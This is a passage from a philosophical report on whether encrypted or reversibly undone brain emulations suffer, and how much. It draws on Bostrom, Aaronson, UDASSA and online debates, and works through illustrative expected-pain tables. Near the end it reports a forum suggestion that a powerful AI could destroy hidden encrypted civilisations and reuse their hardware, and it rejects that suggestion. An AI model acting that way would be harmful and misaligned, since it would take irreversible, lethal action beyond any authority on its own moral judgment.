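The repetition is also uneven. The machine runs the first segment 1,024 times, half of them forward, but the last segment only once. If we count only forward passes, a fever in Ruth's first month happens 512 times, while an equally bad fever in her last month happens once.

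Subtracting the inverse passes from the forward passes always leaves a single run of one segment. If the machine has divided Ruth's life into 1,024 segments, this is the last one, because the machine has undone all the others. Anyone who thinks that an inverse pass cancels the experience of the forward pass would then have to say that Ruth's life contained four weeks of experience, even though she remembers all eighty years at the end. This is a good reason to reject that rule.

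The totals change again if the machine uses Bennett's older method within each segment, copying Ruth's state at the end and immediately clearing the history. It would then store only one segment's history at a time, or about 0.3 zettabytes, plus a few copies of her state. But each of the 59,049 segment runs would contain a full forward pass and a full inverse pass. Counting forward passes gives 4,613 years, counting all passes gives 9,226, and subtracting inverse passes from forward passes gives zero.

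Counting distinct experiences avoids this dependence on the engineer, but it means accepting Unification, which implies that a thousand ordinary runs of Ruth's hour with the same letter would contain no more pain than one. If Duplication is true and inverse passes contain no experience, we should count forward passes. The large totals are surprising but not contradictory, because the machine simulates Ruth's first month hundreds of times and computes her thoughts each time.

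### Do extra gates or extra time add experience?

An encrypted run takes far more computation than an ordinary one, because each of Ruth's logical operations requires a long series of operations on ciphertexts. Bostrom's account implies that the extra computation adds no experience. He says that added circuitry produces another experience only if it is insulated from the original circuitry and could produce one by itself. The extra gates in an encrypted run handle noise and very long numbers, and they wouldn't simulate anybody without the rest of the machine.

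Counting gates can also underestimate the amount of experience. Some schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and an operator could run a separate Ruth in each place with the same multiplications. Changing the letter in one place would affect only that Ruth. By Bostrom's standard there would be thousands of toothaches, just as there would be two computations in Wegloop and Vach's example with two keys.

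Encryption also makes the run slower. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether a pain's length should mean its objective or its subjective duration. If objective duration is what matters, a 30,000-fold slowdown makes Ruth's toothache 30,000 times longer, and a faster chip would reduce her suffering without changing anything she notices.

Subjective duration is the more plausible measure of how much experience an emulation has. A machine that takes 30,000 times longer for each step is much like one that pauses between steps, and pausing Ruth wouldn't prolong her pain.

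### Can there be a fraction of an experience?

Bostrom gives a precise meaning to the idea that a run might contain less pain even though the pain feels exactly the same. He imagines a computer whose gates are inherently unreliable. An AND gate, for example, might give the right output with a probability of 99% even when no fault interferes with it. If every gate happens to give the right output throughout a run, the computer goes through all the right states, partly by luck.

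A computer with almost perfectly reliable gates carries out its program, while one whose gates give completely random outputs can only imitate the program by chance. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls smoothly from one to zero as the gates become less reliable, so that a run might contain, say, 0.85 of a mind. He finds it implausible that the whole experience would disappear at some exact level of reliability.

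As this number falls, there is less pain but the pain is no fainter, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches.

This weakens the argument from gradual replacement. If only the quantity of experience falls, a person who still describes it as vivid isn't mistaken, because what remains is as vivid as before. Someone who thinks Ruth's pain fades as the key moves away could give the same answer.

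But they would still need a reason to think the quantity of experience falls. In Bostrom's example, the gates become less reliable. Moving the key doesn't affect any gate, and an encrypted gate in an exact scheme gives the right result every time, as long as the noise stays within its limit. So his argument gives no reason to count an encrypted Ruth as a fraction.

### How long a program does it take to find Ruth?

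Another way of measuring experience does seem to count an encrypted mind for less. Wei Dai first proposed this measure, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), and Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains its two parts.

The universal distribution assigns a weight to every pattern of information. Imagine feeding a random program to a computer that can run any program. The weight of a pattern is the probability that the computer outputs it. Each extra bit halves the chance of hitting on a particular program by luck, so short programs contribute the most. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the pattern, the weight is roughly

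2⁻ᴷ.

Under the self-selection assumption, you should treat your present moment of experience as randomly selected from all such moments, with higher-weight moments more likely. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, was less confident about this assumption than about the weights.

Describing a brain directly would take a huge number of bits, so Finney expects the shortest program that describes somebody like us to have two parts. One part generates a universe from simple laws, and the other finds the person in it. Exact copies of the person count, because they give the program more places to find the same pattern.

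Paul Christiano independently reached the same view in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. In his version, running two simulations of a brain generally doubles the weight of its experiences. Each simulation's weight also depends on how hard it is to specify the physical processes that make up its thoughts. He therefore gives up the idea that only the program matters, not the hardware, and considers this an advantage.

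Finney's and Christiano's versions may give different totals for a reversible machine. Finney assigns weights to single moments, and Ruth's state at half past three is the same in both passes, so his version seems to count the moments in both passes. Christiano's program has to locate a network of causes, which may be different when the machine runs in reverse.

Now suppose that a program of L bits can find Ruth when she runs unencrypted. To find her in an encrypted run, the program also needs instructions for decryption, which take d bits, and the secret key. If the owner generated the key from 128 random bits, writing those bits into the program brings the weight down to

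2⁻⁽ᴸ ⁺ ᵈ ⁺ ¹²⁸⁾.

Ignoring d, the encrypted toothache has 2⁻¹²⁸ times the weight of the ordinary one, so about 3.4 × 10³⁸ encrypted runs would equal one unencrypted run in weight. This calculation and the ones that follow are this report's own.

### A short program can search for the key

The program can find the key by trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities and keeping the one that works, so it doesn't have to contain the key. This would take impossibly long, but the instructions are short, and the universal distribution depends only on the length of a program. A commenter on Christiano's post made the general point that a computation that takes a lot of resources is not necessarily complex.

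The search needs a way to recognise the right key. If the owner has published the bootstrapping keys, the program can test each candidate against them. Otherwise, it can check whether the decrypted bits change as Ruth's emulation requires. A wrong key would almost always fail this second test within a few gates.

The instructions for the search also take up some bits, and whether they need fewer than 128 depends on the programming language. But their length barely changes when the key gets longer. With a key of 10,000 random bits, writing out the key would reduce the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, while searching for it would reduce the weight by about as much as before. Encryption therefore reduces Ruth's weight by a roughly fixed factor, however secure it is.

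The penalty can return if long calculations also reduce the weight. One such rule adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys then adds at least 128 bits, so searching for the key saves nothing compared with writing it into the program.

Even this works only if we penalize the search separately. The program also has to generate the universe that contains Ruth. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so updating each of them once would take about 10⁸⁰ steps. If testing a key takes a trillion steps, the whole search for a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10⁵⁰, which is negligible by comparison. If the penalty depends on the total running time, the search adds almost nothing to it. To get the factor of 2⁻¹²⁸, we would have to penalize the steps that find Ruth but not the steps that generate the universe around her, and it isn't clear why her pain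 should depend on that.

### Problems with measuring experience this way

Another difficulty, besides running time, is that the measure gives Ruth's toothache some weight even if no machine ever runs her file. If the unencrypted file exists at any point in the history of the universe, a program can find it there and calculate her hour itself. Christiano accepts a similar conclusion, since he suspects that the mathematical possibility of his thoughts is enough for experience. But this makes the measure of limited use for deciding what a particular run adds.

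The size of the hardware matters too. Christiano considers a simulation on a computer two atoms thick, which somebody splits into two computers one atom thick. Splitting doubles the number of copies but makes each harder to specify, and under at least some circumstances these effects cancel. In those cases, the thick computer had as much weight as the two thin ones together. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks splitting it creates a second experience.

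A slow computer might gain weight in the same way. If an encrypted run takes 30,000 times longer to compute each moment of Ruth's hour, a program that finds her by position and time has 30,000 times as many correct times to choose from. That saves about 15 bits, which would offset some of the bits needed for decryption. A program that found the computer by what it does rather than by its coordinates would save less.

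The choice of programming language also affects the result. Switching languages changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can easily exceed 128 and, as one commenter objected to Christiano, can be large enough to matter. When Dai asked a similar question, Christiano replied that he had no idea how to choose.

Dai later gave up UDASSA. His *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007) imagines that you have to make a choice to benefit your survivors. In one possible situation, there are 90 extra copies of you, all identical and certain to choose as you do. Counting copies suggests that you are probably in that situation, but to help your survivors you should ignore the copies and consider only how likely each situation is.

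Finney replied that you should also ignore the numbers if the 91 were different people, yet nobody would conclude from this that only one of them existed. His reply is convincing, because the number of experiences can be a fact about the world and still be irrelevant to a decision about somebody else's welfare.

### Does experience have an amount at all?

Bostrom expects a hard-line physicalist to say that the question of how much experience a run contains is only about words. On this view, once you have described every pass and every gate, there is no further fact about whether the run contains one toothache or 29. Bostrom replies that the question has real content because the answer affects other questions, such as whether it is wrong to copy a brain in pain.

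The physicalist can accept that we need to decide how much to care about each run while denying that there is an amount of experience for us to discover. The weights in UDASSA could then express how much somebody cares about each moment, and people who chose different weights wouldn't disagree about any fact.

Others reject only fractions, because they think an experience either occurs or doesn't. They can count Ruth's forward passes but can't make sense of 0.85 of a toothache. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda leaves open whether there are degrees of consciousness. Bostrom considers the possibility that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer has carried out the program. He thinks that even then we could adopt fractional numbers as a more precise version of our ordinary concept of a mind, much as we measure a stick's length instead of just calling it long or short.

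## Does hiding or undoing a harm change its moral weight?

Under the arrow-of-time condition, an emulation could behave exactly like a human and plead for its life, yet nobody would do wrong by killing or torturing it. Aaronson admits that this may sound deeply immoral.

He replies by asking what it would mean to kill or torture such a system. If somebody destroys Ruth's running emulation, the operator can restore her from a backup. If somebody tortures her, the machine can "untorture" her by uncomputing the torture along with her memories of it. He concludes that an act can have irreversible moral consequences only if it affects an irreversible system.

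He applies the same reasoning to Schrödinger's cat. He claims that the experiment involves no cruelty, because experimenters with enough control to prove that the cat was in a combination of alive and dead states could also revive it.

### Reversing a death is not the same as undoing a pain

This argument contains two claims. The first is that a death isn't really a death if somebody can reverse it, and the second is that suffering doesn't count if somebody undoes it. You can accept the first and reject the second.

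Death is bad largely because the victim loses the rest of her life. If the operator stops Ruth at four o'clock and restarts her on Friday, she loses none of her life. If the operator restores her from the three o'clock backup, she loses an hour. Neither is much like dying. But if the operator keeps her file and nobody ever runs it again, she loses as much as if the operator had destroyed it.

Pain is bad while it lasts, whatever happens later. In Schrödinger's story, a poison kills the cat. If the poison hurts, the cat suffers before it dies, and bringing it back to life doesn't show that the poison was painless.

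A participant in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* was reluctant to rule out that reversibility changes consciousness, noting that death largely loses its meaning if it is reversible. But the concept of pain, unlike that of death, doesn't include permanence.

The distinction also matters for the condition itself. In a reply to a comment, Aaronson starts from the moral difference that copying and rewinding seem to make, then makes a "speculative leap" to the view that perhaps we shouldn't regard a system as conscious if we can copy and rewind it. He suspects that questions about who is conscious belong with questions about what we should value. If rewinding changes only the meaning of killing, his argument gives no reason to doubt that Ruth can suffer.

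### Is running a torture simulation worse than writing it down?

Daniel Freeman, commenting on the talk, imagined a quantum computer that reversibly simulates two copies of him talking in a sealed box. He granted that a copy's experience would be no different from his own. But if the program simulated torture instead, he didn't see how running it could be worse than writing down its initial conditions.

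The initial conditions and the program already determine everything the victims will do, and a sealed, reversible run changes nothing outside the box. Freeman thought it would matter by degrees if the simulation were connected to the world, for instance by a button that heats the simulated room or a microphone for talking to the copies.

The best reply uses what he has already granted. If the copies' experiences are like his, running the program causes pain that writing numbers on paper doesn't. He could say that the written numbers already contain the pain, but then leaving the machine off wouldn't prevent any pain. The sealed box limits what the operator can do during the run, but the operator still decides whether to start it.

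*an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, an online post, describes a similar case with a living victim. Someone grabs John Smith off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, then restores his mind and body to their earlier state. The post assumes this is wrong, even though it leaves no permanent record or consequence. Freeman could answer that a living brain is irreversible and a sealed simulation isn't. But that is a reason to doubt that the simulation feels anything, and he has already accepted that it does.

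Aaronson also suggests that if undone suffering is real, the experimenters could simulate the victims again and give them indescribable joy. This might compensate them, but compensation makes sense only if something bad happened to them.

### Should Ruth accept an offer to undo her hour?

Suppose that at four o'clock the operator offers to undo Ruth's hour for her benefit. Whether this helps depends on what happens during the inverse pass:

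| What is true of undone runs | Hours of pain if the operator leaves her alone | Hours of pain if the operator undoes the hour | Effect of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the forward pass hurts | 1 | 1 | None |
| The inverse pass hurts too | 1 | 2 | Repeats the harm |
| Undoing makes it false that her tooth ever hurt | 1 | 0 | Helps |
| She feels nothing in any run that somebody could undo | 0 | 0 | None |

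Another possible view is that she feels nothing only if the operator actually undoes the run. In practice this has the same effect as the third row, because the operator's decision at four determines whether she was ever in pain.

Even if undoing the hour doesn't reduce the pain, it removes her memory of it, which could be a kindness after something traumatic. But the operator can remove the memory more safely by deleting her present state and loading the three o'clock file, which gives the same Ruth without the risk that an inverse pass causes a second toothache. As far as her pain is concerned, the only reason to prefer undoing is the hope that it cancels what she felt.

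Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inverse pass hurts and a 2% chance that undoing cancels the pain. Undoing the hour then adds 0.08 hours of expected pain, or about five minutes, while loading the old file adds none. Ruth might refuse both, because she would lose her brother's letter and her reply.

### What nobody can do without the key

Encrypting a computation hides any pain in it but doesn't undo that pain. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes a test: if you couldn't tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, both deserve equal moral weight. Ruth can't tell from the inside whether she is encrypted, so by this test her toothache matters equally either way. According to a 2016 update to the essay, the test doesn't settle which physical processes count as versions of you. It therefore can't show that the encrypted Ruth feels anything,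 only that her pain matters as much as anyone's if she does.

An encrypted run also differs from an encrypted recording. The post about John Smith also imagines a computer that simulates his torture, saves every step, and later loads the steps back into memory. In the next version, somebody has encrypted the saved steps and lost the key. In the last, the key is as long as the data, so the stored bytes could just as well describe a happy brain. The post treats the last case as obviously harmless but doesn't settle where in the sequence the wrong disappears. One commenter answered that the torture happened when the computer first calculated it, and that loading the steps again adds nothing. But the commenter was unsure about a simulation run under homomorphic encryption, where the machine does calculate each step.

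Suppose an operator hosts a hundred such simulations without the secret key. The operator can't check how anyone inside is doing, so if one of them is in agony, the operator can stop all hundred simulations or stop one at random, but can't tell which is the right one. If Ruth asks the operator to stop, her request comes out as a ciphertext that the operator can't distinguish from any other message.

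Academic work on the welfare of digital minds seems to contain almost nothing on encrypted or undone minds as a separate moral problem. The most direct discussion is probably an online one, *ethics and anthropics of homomorphically encrypted*, about what a powerful AI should do if it finds an encrypted civilisation. One participant suggests that the AI could send in an encrypted copy of itself, which could change what was happening inside. Another doubts that the copy could understand an unfamiliar world without a manual.

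Ruth's designers could write the manual or give her some control. If the encrypted machine calculated a painless next state alongside the ordinary one and let Ruth choose between them, she could switch off her own pain without anyone outside knowing. But the designers would have to build this in before the run.

Another participant in the discussion argues that secrecy is itself a bad sign. A civilisation could publish a mathematical proof about conditions inside without revealing everything. The best ones would do so, then the next best, until only the worst had a reason to stay hidden. The participant concludes that the AI might as well destroy those and use the hardware for happier, unencrypted minds. Someone else replies that killing people is bad, and that a civilisation's situation may not reflect what its inhabitants want. This reply is convincing in Ruth's case, because she didn't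 choose to be encrypted. Her owner's secrecy is a reason to suspect the owner. And a proof would help only if someone could first specify which numbers in her simulated brain amount to pain.

### Wegloop and Vach's caution

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm done to simulated minds. If Wegloop and Vach are right that consciousness can't be simulated, simulating somebody suffering might be ethically equivalent to simulating somebody happy, because neither simulation would generally produce the experience it appears to show. They add that this doesn't make it ethical to run either one, since nobody knows what experiences, if any, the machine does produce. Simulated torture could also harm the people who watch it, or be wrong because of what its maker intends.

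They nevertheless think it may sometimes be best to treat a simulation as if it felt what a human would feel. People are biased towards believing that actions they benefit from cause no suffering, as the treatment of animals shows. Learning to ignore apparent suffering might also weaken people's empathy, and the argument may contain a mistake.

Their advice is easy to follow when the happy simulation takes no more resources to run than the miserable one. Choosing the happy one probably makes no difference if they are right about consciousness, but it prevents suffering if they are wrong.

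### A worked choice

The decision is harder when reducing the risk has a cost. Suppose an operator wants an hour of work from Ruth that would spare a living person a quarter of an hour of toothache. Unexpectedly, Ruth's own tooth will start to hurt, equally badly, as soon as the run begins. An operator who can read her state would notice after six minutes and give her a simulated painkiller. The following probabilities are purely illustrative:

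- There is a 50% chance that an ordinary emulation feels pain.
- If it does, there is an 80% chance that an encrypted one does too.
- If an ordinary emulation feels pain and the machine then undoes the run, there is an 80% chance that the pain happens once, a 15% chance that it happens twice and a 5% chance that it doesn't happen at all.

| How the operator runs Ruth | Calculation | Expected hours of pain |
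|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, unwatched | 0.5 × 1 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary run, watched | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Encrypted run | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary run, unwatched; copy the work, then undo | 0.5 × (0.8 + 2 × 0.15) | 0.55 |

Only the watched run causes less expected pain than the 0.25 hours it prevents. Compared with an unwatched run, encryption reduces the expected pain by a fifth, while watching her reduces it by nine-tenths.

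The encrypted run would be better than the watched one only if the 80% figure were instead below 10%. Kosoy, who argues that encrypted minds have no experiences, could accept a figure that low. The 50% figure doesn't change the comparison because it affects both runs equally.

### Do tiny chances of vast populations take over?

The same arithmetic gives strange results with extreme numbers. Suppose somebody claims that a sealed box contains 10²⁰ encrypted minds in pain, and the operator thinks the claim has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. The expected number of victims is 100 million, so the operator should apparently deal with the box before helping a million people who are certainly in pain.

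A participant in the discussion of encrypted civilisations raised this objection with black holes. Suppose physicists discover that every black hole contains a universe, and many people guess that a typical universe has more pain than pleasure. The participant thought a morality that required us to destroy all the black holes would leave no room to live, since anyone outside our universe could destroy us for the same reason. Another participant was willing to accept that we probably should destroy them if we couldn't otherwise make sure that what happened inside was ethical.

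Hardware limits how many encrypted minds can run at a given speed. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that electronics is fast enough that a digital mind might live many lifetimes in a few hours, and they quote a warning that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the biological suffering in the planet's history. But if encryption slows computing by a factor of 30,000, hardware that could run a million ordinary emulations could run only about 33 encrypted ones at the same speed. The operator can therefore reject the claim about the box by checking its size and power supply, though this doesn't help with black holes.

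If the operator ignores every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, they could overlook a harm that is very likely overall. Suppose a company runs ten million machines, and each has an independent one-in-two-million chance of containing somebody in pain. Every machine falls below the threshold, yet there is a 99% chance that at least one contains a victim, and the expected number is five.

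It makes more sense to ask what evidence supports the numbers. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* counts an AI system as a digital mind only if there is enough evidence that it is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. A small probability can rest on good evidence. Stephen, a commenter on Aaronson's talk, suggested using the Vaidman procedure to find out whether a plan would cause suffering, with hardly any chance of making simulated people suffer. Aaronson asked whether this would still be wrong if the chance were one in a billion and ten billion people would suffer. The expected number of victims is ten. The operator would know the probability and the number of people from the design of the experiment, whereas both are guesses for the sealed box.
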